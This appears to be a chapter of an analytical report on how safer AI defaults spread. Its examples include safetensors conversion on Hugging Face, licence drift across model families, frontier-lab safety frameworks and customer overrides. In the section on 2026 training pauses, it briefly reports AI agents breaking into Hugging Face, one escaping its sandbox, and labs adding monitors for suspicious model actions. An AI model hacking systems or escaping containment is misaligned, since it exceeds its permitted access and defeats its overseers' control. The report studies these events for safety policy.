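Bhaumik and Masuda suggest that placing fixed adopters in the opinion network might promote cooperation more cheaply than placing permanent cooperators in the first network, though they have not tested this. Among AI developers, that would mean promoting an easy default in the hope that those who adopt it also gain more influence over whether others adopt a costly safety practice. A safety organisation would need to map both networks beforehand, because the same default could help the costly practice in one industry and hinder it in another.

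## How safer defaults spread among open-model developers

Developers who share open models leave better records than most firms. On Hugging Face, each model is stored in a repository, a folder that records every change to its files. Anyone can look up when a developer added safetensors, the file format that can't run hidden code, and whether someone else had proposed the change.

### One tool made most of the conversions

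Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, studied 1,032 model repositories that existed before the Safetensors format came out in September 2022 and had last changed in 2024. They checked the file formats in all 4,889 commits (recorded changes) that touched a model file.

Only 418 of those commits added a safetensors file. One person made the first three, six days after the release. That person belonged to the organisations that owned the models and also contributed to the safetensors project. Of the 418, 95.7% merged a proposal from a tool that Hugging Face had built to convert PyTorch files automatically, and only about 18 in two years came about in any other way.

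Anyone can run the tool on any public repository, and the repository's owner can then accept, reject or ignore the proposed change. A user can thus ask a developer for a safer file, which is closer to the push rule than to copying. Across 35,094 repositories, owners had merged only 13.9% of the tool's proposals, and 83.5% were still open. Hugging Face staff were the exception, with a merge rate of 93%, while developers outside the company left 84.3% of proposals open. The staff may well have been dealing with their own repositories or with colleagues, so the gap doesn't measure how persuasive they were.

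The timing doesn't look like a default passing from neighbour to neighbour either. If the 418 commits had been spread evenly, there would have been less than one a day, but the tool made 131 conversions on March 27, 2024 alone. Casey and colleagues found no direct evidence of the cause, though they suspect a new version of the tool, because security researchers had shown in February how to hijack the conversion service.

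Copying may still have affected which proposals developers accepted. The merge rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, perhaps because developers grew more confident as they saw the format elsewhere, but a better tool would also have raised the rate.

Few owners explained their decision. Casey and colleagues found only 27 proposals with at least two comments from people. Developers mostly wanted to check that the converted file still worked, and some reported corrupted files or worse results. One wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in faster loading. *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains that the format's layout also lets a program save memory by loading only part of a large model. If many developers care mainly about speed, safetensors has a selection advantage largely unrelated to safety.

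Nearly all the repositories that converted (394, or 98.7%) also kept their old PyTorch files. They therefore held both states at once, which the voter model doesn't allow. Keeping the old file lets developers convert without breaking programs that rely on it, but those programs remain exposed to any code hidden in the file.

These percentages imply that about 399 of the 1,032 repositories, or 39%, had converted. The rate for all older models is probably lower, because the sample left out every repository that nobody had changed in 2024, and merging a conversion may itself have counted as a change.

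### New models and old ones

Two later counts show how common pickle, the older and riskier format, still is. In March 2025, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 929, or 9.3%, of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

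Kellas and colleagues included models of every age and relied on file extensions, while Qin and colleagues included only new models and tested the unclear files, so the two figures don't measure a fall from 45% to 9%. But the gap is large enough to suggest that developers of new models rarely choose pickle and that many older repositories still contain it.

In the voter model, only existing members can spread a default, but on Hugging Face, newly added models may account for much of the spread. The site held about 1.0 million models in August 2024, and by April 2026 it held 2.7 million, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). As a rough illustration, suppose that 45% of the older models and 9% of the newer ones contained pickle files. Even if none of the older models changed, the overall share would drop to about 22%.

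If a training library saves models as safetensors by default, newcomers who use it can adopt the format without copying anyone or even making a choice.

Use can also grow while share falls. In the two years to March 2025, monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion. About 1.7 billion of those went to repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may have fetched only the safer file. Some very popular models still use pickle, though. The most downloaded one that Qin and colleagues found, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

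In April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) presents the move as a way to secure model distribution. Firms that compete with Hugging Face may now find safetensors easier to adopt, though it is too early to tell.

### A safer loader that some libraries switch off

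PyTorch instead made pickle files safer to open. Its restricted loader blocks any function that isn't on an approved list. The loader became an option in late 2022, and from version 2.4 PyTorch warned users that it would become the default. That happened in version 2.6, which came out on January 29, 2025, according to Weekly Project News.

The restricted loader can't open every harmless file. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader refuses. Users had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in the latest month. In the loader's announcement, mikaylagawarecki tells developers with such files to approve the missing functions one by one or, for some file types, to switch the restriction off.

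Some library maintainers have switched off PyTorch's restricted loader for all their users. Flair, a text-processing library, disables it because Flair's own models need functions the loader doesn't allow. A developer who upgrades PyTorch and then opens a model through Flair gets the old, riskier behaviour without having chosen it. Counting PyTorch upgrades would therefore overstate how many people the change protects, since it protects only those whose other libraries keep the restricted loader on.

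The restricted loader might also slow the move to safetensors, because developers have less to gain from converting pickle files that their users can already open more safely. Nobody seems to have measured whether conversions slowed after January 2025.

### Where open-model use is concentrated

Download records roughly show which open-model developers matter most. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed weekly downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply as hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators. Concentration rose again in 2025, partly because the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of recent downloads.

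Many of the most popular suppliers don't train models from scratch. Three groups that repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together had over 22% of recent downloads. They compress models or convert them to formats that run well on particular software. When one of them picks a format, its users get that format whatever the original developer chose. A safety organisation that wanted to change file formats might therefore achieve more by persuading a repackager than by persuading a famous lab.

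The effective number of developers can also be calculated from the download shares, in the same way as the effective population size. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the largest developer had 16.4% of downloads and the next nine had between 2.2% and 9.6% each. With an allowance for developers outside the top ten, the effective number is between 18 and 22.

If developers' influence on each other were proportional to their downloads, this market would behave like a fully connected population of about 20 developers, roughly the size at which a 5% selection advantage starts to outweigh chance. But downloads measure use, and the developer of a popular model may have little influence on how others set their defaults.

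### What model families pass on

Open models also have family trees, because many developers adapt a model that somebody else released. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of the 18 models adapted directly from it were themselves adapted. Some other lines run to nearly 40 generations.

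In such a tree, settings pass only from parent to child, so the founding model is in the same position as a lab that copies nobody. If copying were perfect, every descendant would keep the founding model's settings.

In practice, copying is imperfect. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 inheritances and found that the child model's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of them. If each inheritance independently had that chance of changing the licence, and nobody restored the original, about 44% of models would still have the founder's licence after five generations and 20% after ten.

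The changes mostly go one way. When Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, 84% of the changes followed that order. Restrictive licences tend to come early in it and permissive ones late. For example, Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses of the model and requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include the same agreement. When developers drop this licence, the most common replacements are the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such terms. If use restrictions count as a safer default, this default often disappears from adapted models even though the licence requires developers to keep it.

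Model cards, which describe what a model is for, how well it performs and what risks it has, also shrink. On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of adapted models have cards that include a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appear in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, but hardly ever in those of merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues therefore suspect that the shorter cards come from the software packages people use for fine-tuning.

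#### Comparing licence changes with the noise threshold

To compare the licence figure with the noise threshold, which is about 1 divided by the effective population size, we have to make three assumptions:

- each inheritance counts as one turn of copying;
- a changed licence is an unprompted switch, not a copy of some other model's licence;
- licences come in two kinds, and switches are equally likely in both directions.

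The noise rate is then about 15%, which is above the threshold for any effective population larger than 7. With about 20 effective developers, the threshold would be 5%, so copying alone would not keep them agreed on one kind of licence.

The third assumption is wrong, because most changes go in the same direction. Noise that favours one option can produce a lasting majority without any copying, so the wide use of a permissive licence is not evidence of imitation. The first assumption is also doubtful, because a model usually inherits its licence once, while a firm in the voter model keeps reconsidering its choice.

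In a closed population, models with restrictive licences would become rare, and the flow towards permissive licences would shrink until it matched the flow in the other direction. The recorded flows are far from balanced, probably because labs keep releasing new founding models with restrictive licences.

The 15% figure may also be a poor guide to other defaults. A developer can change a licence label by editing one line, whereas converting a model file takes a tool and some testing. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent rate for file formats.

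#### Why siblings should differ more than they do

Random copying errors leave a recognisable pattern in a family. Take a single setting with two possible values, and suppose that each child independently changes its parent's value with probability e. Parent and child then agree with probability

1 − e.

Two siblings agree if both kept the parent's value or both changed it, which has probability

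(1 − e)² + e².

Parent and child are more likely to agree than two siblings whenever e is below one half, and the difference is e(1 − 2e). With e = 0.15, parent and child agree 85% of the time and siblings 74.5%. Siblings differ more often because each can have its own error.

Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of related models, including licence, task, languages and tags, and found that siblings were more alike on average than parent and child. Independent errors at a rate of 15% can't explain this, because they would make a model resemble its parent more than its siblings.

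To see what could, let e vary between settings and between families. Parent and child then differ in a share of settings equal to the average of e. Siblings differ in a share equal to twice the average of e minus twice the average of e². So siblings are more alike if

(average of e²) / (average of e) > 1/2.

The ratio on the left is the chance that a second child changed a setting, given that the first child did. If each child independently had a 15% chance of changing each setting, the ratio would be 15%. Siblings are more alike than parent and child only if the ratio is above 50%, so siblings must often make the same change.

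Shared tools would produce this pattern, and so would customers who all want, for example, a model that works in English under a permissive licence. Developers of sibling models might also imitate each other. Part of the similarity could even come from how Hugging Face labels models. It gives each fine-tuned model a tag that names its parent, so all the children of one model share a tag that the parent doesn't have. Laufer and colleagues favour pressures from the surrounding market and community, but they can't tell from their data how much each cause contributes.

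### How similarity passes for imitation

Any study that looks for copying among linked developers faces the same difficulty. Two developers may adopt a safer default one after the other because the second copied the first, because both read about the same break-in, or because both care about security, which may also be why they are linked. Sociologists call the tendency to form links with similar people *homophily*.

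Homophily alone can produce a large apparent copying effect. Suppose half of all developers care a lot about security, and each year 30% of those in this group who haven't yet adopted a safer default do so. In the other half, only 2% do. Suppose also that nine in ten links connect developers in the same half, and that nobody copies anybody.

A developer who hasn't adopted by the end of the first year has a 24% chance of adopting in the second year if a given neighbour has adopted, and a 12% chance if that neighbour hasn't. The neighbour's adoption is only a sign that the developer is more likely to care about security, but a researcher who couldn't see which developers cared about security would conclude that one adopting neighbour doubles the chance of adoption.

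Adjusting for known differences helps only if researchers have measured the ones that matter. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that observational data generally can't separate homophily from contagion when an unmeasured trait affects both who is linked and who adopts. Researchers can record budgets and team sizes fairly easily, but it is much harder to measure how much a team worries about hidden code in model files.

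More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because a million developers like those in the example would still show chances of 24% and 12%, just with smaller error bars.

### How programmers pick up new tools

The closest large study of exposure and adoption comes from ordinary software. Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020), in *Heard It through the Gitvine*, followed 168,510 projects from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Many projects display badges, small images on their front page that show, for example, whether the latest version passes its tests. Because each project's history records when a badge appeared, the researchers could date the adoption of 12 quality tools, such as automatic testing services. They also tracked five simpler badges and chat tools for comparison.

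They then linked projects in several ways. Two projects had a shared contributor if the same person had written code for both, a watching link if someone who followed one project's updates later wrote code for the other, and a dependency link if one used the other's code. For each four-week period, Lamba and colleagues counted how many of each project's linked projects had already adopted the tool, and estimated how this affected the rate of adoption. They adjusted for the project's activity and popularity, among other things.

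The table gives hazard ratios for eight tools and badges. A ratio of 2 means that a project adopts twice as fast when it has about 2.7 times as many linked adopters.

| Tool or badge | Shared contributors | Watching | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis (testing) | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Circle (testing) | 2.14 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| Codeship (testing) | 2.63 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Appveyor (testing) | 1.92 | 1.07 | 1.95 |
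| Coveralls (test coverage) | 1.67 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| Codeclimate (test coverage) | 1.86 | 0.83 | 1.86 |
| Licence badge | 2.38 | 0.78 | 1.91 |
| Download-count badge | 1.78 | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Shared contributors had a clear effect in every case. Doubling the number of adopters among projects with shared contributors raised the adoption rate by an estimated 24% for Travis to 95% for Codeship. With a fixed number of neighbours, doubling the adopters would raise the rate by 100% under plain copying and by 300% under the two-choices rule. The results therefore give no sign that projects wait for several others to adopt first.

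Lamba and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no threshold. But they assumed a smooth relationship between exposure and adoption, which would make a threshold hard to detect. They also used the number of adopting neighbours, whereas the copying rule depends on the share of neighbours that have adopted.

A programmer who likes Travis on one project may set it up on the next without imitating anyone. An employer might also require the tool on all its projects. Lamba and colleagues wanted to adjust for adoption within the same organisation, but had to drop that variable because it overlapped too much with shared contributors. The strongest effect in the table could therefore partly reflect company policy.

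Watching, the closest of the three to pure observation, had almost no effect. Only Appveyor's ratio was significantly above 1, and four of the eight ratios were below 1. If AI developers behave similarly, they may change few defaults after reading a lab's documentation and more after hiring one of its engineers.

Projects also adopted what similar projects used. Where linked projects had similar descriptions on their front pages, the hazard ratios in these models ranged from 1.46 to 5.41. These projects may simply need the same tools. Appveyor, which has the highest ratio, is a testing service for Windows, so projects that run on Windows have an obvious reason to choose it.

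The quality tools didn't seem to need more social exposure than the simple badges, although they take more work to set up. Lamba and colleagues had predicted they would. The result is tentative because the comparison group had only five items, but it counts somewhat against the idea that harder changes need more examples.

The study also fits the idea that well-connected people often adopt new practices early. Among programmers who introduced badges, each additional 1,000 followers was associated with about 10% higher odds of being among the first 16% to do so.

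*A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (Ma, Mockus and colleagues, 2019) examined how R programmers chose between two rival packages for handling data tables. Programmers tended to choose the package that was closer to them in the networks of shared code and shared authorship. They also favoured packages whose maintainers responded quickly to reported problems, so they weren't copying regardless of quality.

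Weak links such as watching may still help programmers discover things. *The Strength of Weak Ties Between Open-Source Developers* (Fang, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that, across more than 37,000 Python projects, the projects a team had starred (bookmarked) predicted the novelty of its later work better than those it had written code for. Novelty here means combining packages that programmers rarely use together, so the finding is about new ideas rather than the spread of one tool. Programmers may learn of a safer format through a weak link but adopt it only when a colleague who already uses it helps them.

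### Records and experiments that could separate the causes

Much of the data already exists. Commit histories show when a repository changed its file format and whether a tool proposed the change. Laufer and colleagues have published their model family trees, and Longpre and colleagues have published their weekly download records. The family trees are a snapshot, so researchers would need to use the commit histories to work out which related model changed first. They would also have to allow for changes to Hugging Face itself. Laufer and colleagues warn that the site's new fields and automatic documentation affect what developers report about their models.

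If researchers knew when each developer changed its defaults, they could compare how well neighbours who had already adopted safer defaults and neighbours who adopted them later predict a developer's change. Because a developer can't copy a choice that a neighbour hasn't made yet, similarity or shared circumstances are the likely cause if both groups predict the change equally well. If the earlier adopters predict it much better, that is evidence of copying, though news that reaches one developer before another could produce the same pattern.

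PyTorch 2.6, which made the restricted loader the default, allows a second comparison. Some projects upgraded soon after its release and inherited the new default, while others stayed on an older version for reasons unrelated to security. If projects that stayed behind then turned on the restricted loader themselves, and did so more often when they had links to projects that had upgraded, inheritance couldn't explain the pattern. Researchers would have to check each project's code, because a loading setting often leaves no trace in the model files.

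The best evidence would come from an experiment with the conversion tool. Hugging Face could choose at random which repositories receive a proposal. Among those that receive none, it could then compare repositories linked to a recipient with repositories linked only to non-recipients. The two groups would be alike on average, including in security awareness, so any difference in safetensors adoption beyond chance would come from their neighbours' proposals.

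Such an experiment would have to be large, because most owners ignore the proposals. If 14% of owners accept, as in the past, and an accepted proposal doubles a linked repository's chance of adopting from 5% to 10%, the average chance across all proposals would rise only from 5% to 5.7%. Researchers would need about 16,000 linked repositories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hugging Face hosts 2.7 million models, so a sample this large is feasible, provided that outsiders don't run the tool on repositories in the control group.

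Hugging Face could also ask owners who accept a proposal why they did so, with short answers to choose from, such as faster loading, safety, a user's request or another project's example. The experiment would show whether developers influence each other, and the answers would help show whether they copy each other, respond to user pressure or simply learn that the format exists.

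## How frontier labs and their customers set defaults

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish dated policies but no commit history for their safeguards. There are only about ten of these labs, so we can use the policies to go through their main decisions one at a time and ask what prompted each.

### Safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

In a frontier safety framework, a lab sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI.

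| Date | Event | Likeliest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Its own initiative |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | A rival's example or government requests |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Rivals' examples or the coming Seoul summit |
| May 2024 | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promise frameworks in Seoul | Summit pledge |
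| December 2024 | 17 Chinese firms sign joint safety commitments | Industry pledge |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 publish frameworks, and xAI a draft | Seoul deadline |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Law |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0 | Competition |

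Only the second and third rows look much like one lab following another, and both could also be explained by government summits. Before its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI answered that it was already working on a framework. Google DeepMind published its own framework a few days before the Seoul summit opened.

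The Seoul companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Six companies published frameworks that month. Copying would probably have spread publication over the preceding year, so the pledge is the better explanation. But the pledge called for the kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI already had, so their example may have reached the other companies through the governments that organised the summit, a route that the voter model leaves out. Anthropic hoped for something like this, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says that risk governance should be "exportable".

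The 17 Chinese firms, which included DeepSeek, promised measures such as safety teams and adversarial testing, but not individual frameworks with capability thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with such thresholds in July 2025. Recording each company only as "committed" or "not committed" treats these different promises as the same state.

The laws make the later evidence even harder to interpret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and developers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but the Act binds both. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, so the fact that one of them has a framework is almost no evidence of whether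 it imitated others.

The contents of a published framework may still be informative, because a lab can meet a legal duty to publish while weakening what it promises. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company handles legal requirements, such as those of SB 53, in separate documents. Comparing specific clauses across labs and versions is a better way to trace copying than counting frameworks.

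### Commitments that depend on competitors

For 29 months, until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other labs did, so on paper Anthropic was a fixed adopter, a firm that never switches. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the decision to drop the promise as a rollback, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for citing competition as a reason to abandon earlier commitments.

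Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on all developers. If one lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, it says, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose influence. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other labs from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

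Version 3.4, effective from July 8, 2026, also contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In that case, Anthropic will delay development as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

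An agent in the voter model can't follow this rule, because it responds only to its neighbours' settings. Anthropic's obligation to delay would end when a rival caught up in capability, even if that rival's safeguards were excellent.

The second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay its own models until it can. Suppose that 8 of 9 rivals have such safeguards. A voter without them would adopt them on eight ninths of its turns, but the commitment would not apply at all until the ninth rival had them too. If ten labs all acted strictly on this rule, a single careless one could release the other nine from their obligation. (Anthropic says that it may also act cautiously when none of the three applies.)

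The third is much closer to copying. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model. Unlike a voter, Anthropic promises to copy only improvements. If ten labs all watched each other and copied only improvements, a better safeguard at one lab would be certain to reach all ten, after about 5 rounds on average, compared with a 10% chance under plain copying.

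OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause that works in the opposite direction. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment. OpenAI has been revising the framework since August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause may not last.

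A lab's reason for relaxing safeguards when a rival has none matters for forecasts, even though any move towards its neighbour's state may look like copying. A lab that follows OpenAI's clause would need to see the weaker setting, as a copying lab would, and also conclude that its own restraint no longer achieves much. A regulator could change that lab's decision by making the rival safer or by showing that restraint still helps.

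Labs may still be partly copying one another. GovAI hopes that other companies will adopt the public safety roadmap and risk reports that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0, but worries that they will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Pauses in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training for safety reasons, twice.

| When | Lab | What it did | Reason it gave |
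|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed August 18 | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability |
| Disclosed by September 2 | Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents involving its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent escaped its sandbox |
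| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | A higher safety standard, not an incident |

Although the labs' changes alternated, the reasons they gave suggest that at least the first three did not come from copying each other. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the voter model, a switch prompted by a lab's own test results counts as noise because it does not involve copying.

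The usual noise term assumes that firms switch independently, though, and these two did not. They had similar accidents in the same summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. The order in which the labs disclosed their pauses also doesn't show which lab paused first, because Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and may have begun before OpenAI announced its own.

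Both labs also tightened some internal defaults. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and OpenAI isolated its riskier workloads from the internet. Each built a system that monitors models at work and alerts people to suspicious actions. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so low cost does not explain why the labs adopted these measures. Two similar accidents are enough to explain why both labs adopted them within weeks of each other.

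#### Statements spread faster than practices

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that labs should pace the development of frontier models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine. All three referred to Amodei by name, so his example clearly influenced what they said that day, though not necessarily what they believed. Altman had already discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

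An endorsement is easy to give, so the labs' later actions are a better test. Amodei's essay had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. About nine weeks later, on November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups. The pilot is probably the best candidate for copying among frontier labs in 2026. But in the meantime the White House had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and OpenAI had brought in outside groups to study the Hugging Face break-in before Amodei's essay appeared.

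#### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced two further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

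The 14-day wait is closer to a safer default than the training delay, which happens once and ends on its own, because the wait applies to each new frontier model until Anthropic changes the rule. The wait may also have a larger effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A 14-day wait that stayed in force while AI increasingly took over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks.

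Anthropic chose to wait six weeks, much less than it wants from everyone. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would postpone full automation by about two months. One would expect a lab that weighs its competitors' behaviour to choose a shorter wait for itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote in the September essay that the US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down.

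OpenAI published its own proposal later the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay calls for labs to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin mentions no matching delay or waiting period. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a way to measure such limits a week earlier, so the essay was hardly a reaction to Amodei's announcement that morning.

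We can't tell from the first five days after the announcement whether other labs will follow, because we should expect no imitators that soon whether or not labs copy each other. Suppose that ten labs all watch each other and review their practices once a quarter. Even if they changed their practices only by copying one another, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of the other nine had copied Anthropic by December 5.

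### Which links connect the labs

Amodei describes how hiring can spread a practice between labs. When a job candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

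In this account, a lab reacts to losing staff as well as to what a rival does, which makes the process closer to copying a more successful competitor than to the voter model. Each lab is linked to the labs that win its candidates, so a popular employer has extra influence. Suppose three labs each copy lab A on 70% of their turns and each other on the rest, while A copies the three equally often. Then A has an influence weight of 0.7/1.7, or 41%, and each of the others has just under 20%. This agrees with Amodei's view that a leading company can influence the others more strongly.

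Amodei names no particular practice and gives no dates, so nobody can check the claim against the record. The claim also serves his interests because it supports Anthropic's reason for building frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about a practice, which would lead the companies they turned down to overestimate its value for recruiting. Labs could test this by surveying candidates anonymously about why they chose one employer over another.

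#### Research collaboration

Co-authorship is another possible network and, unlike private recruiting conversations, it is public. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared AI safety research, which they associate with deceptive or very capable systems, with AI ethics research, which deals more with present harms and social bias. More than 80% of collaborations were within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

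If settings spread along these links, the separation between the fields alone would hardly slow them down. Since 20% of the links run between the fields, a trail followed from a setting back to its source would cross over about once every five steps. The reliance on a few papers is more worrying. Removing 85% of the cross-links would lower their share to 3.6%, and a trail would then cross only about once every 28 steps. A practice that people adopt only after seeing several examples could have trouble crossing even before those links were removed.

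The separation might also affect some defaults more than others. A filter for hateful content is closer to the work of ethics researchers, while a coding agent's permissions are closer to the work of safety researchers. Two labs could therefore be near neighbours for one default and far apart for the other.

Co-authorship may still be the wrong network, because researchers write papers together but executives decide whether to delay a model and product teams usually choose its default settings. Labs also keep much of their work on safeguards private, and two that never publish together may watch each other closely. Co-authorship links are symmetric, but a small lab may learn far more from a large one than the reverse. In the npm study of JavaScript projects, shared contributors predicted the adoption of tools, while watching a project hardly did. This gives some reason to look at people who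 have worked on both sides of a link. For frontier labs, records of engineers who change employers would probably capture this better than lists of authors.

### Settings that customers inherit

Most firms that use AI don't choose a frontier safety framework. They choose a supplier, and many of their settings come with it.

By default, earlier versions of Gemini 1.5 blocked content that Google's adjustable content filters rated as having a medium or higher chance of being harmful. In September 2024, Google released updated versions that applied these filters only if a customer asked for them. Customers who moved to the updated versions lost the filters if they had never chosen a setting, regardless of what other customers did, but kept any threshold they had set in code.

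Claude Code's default changed in a similar way. Anthropic made the classifier mode the default between August and November. New sessions followed Anthropic's schedule, so thousands of users could switch modes within days without knowing that anyone else had.

Copying would take longer. If each customer copied only its supplier, once per round on average, 63% would have the new setting after one round and 95% after three. A sudden jump on the supplier's release date is therefore a sign of inheritance. A gradual rise could come from either process, because customers who inherit the setting by upgrading software at random times, once per round on average, produce exactly the same curve. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the customers who changed had also just upgraded.

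#### How many customers override a default

Neither Microsoft nor Google seems to have published figures on how many customers change their content filters. Microsoft should have some of this data from customers' requests to switch the filters off.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are the best available, but they were collected under a default that constantly interrupted people. A quarter of sessions began with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users had overridden the default at least once. The first figure is a better guide to how much work the default failed to cover, because the second includes people who overrode it only once.

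An administrator can also override a default for a whole company, as at Garner Health, so the override rate may be very different when measured by organisation than by user.

Overrides matter about as much as market share. Suppose that suppliers with 60% of an industry's customers ship the safer default and that a quarter of those customers override it. Of the other 40%, one in twenty switches the safer setting on. The share of all customers using it is

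0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 47%.

The share would rise to 54% if suppliers with another 10% of customers adopted the safer default, or to 54.5% if the existing suppliers instead halved the override rate. A safety organisation could therefore do as much good by helping a supplier make its safer default less annoying as by persuading another supplier to adopt it.

### Ten labs are too few for the large-network formulas

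If customers mostly inherit their settings, copying matters mainly among the labs. The formulas for consensus time assume a large network, but ten labs form a small one. Below are the average times to agreement in a fully connected network that starts evenly split.

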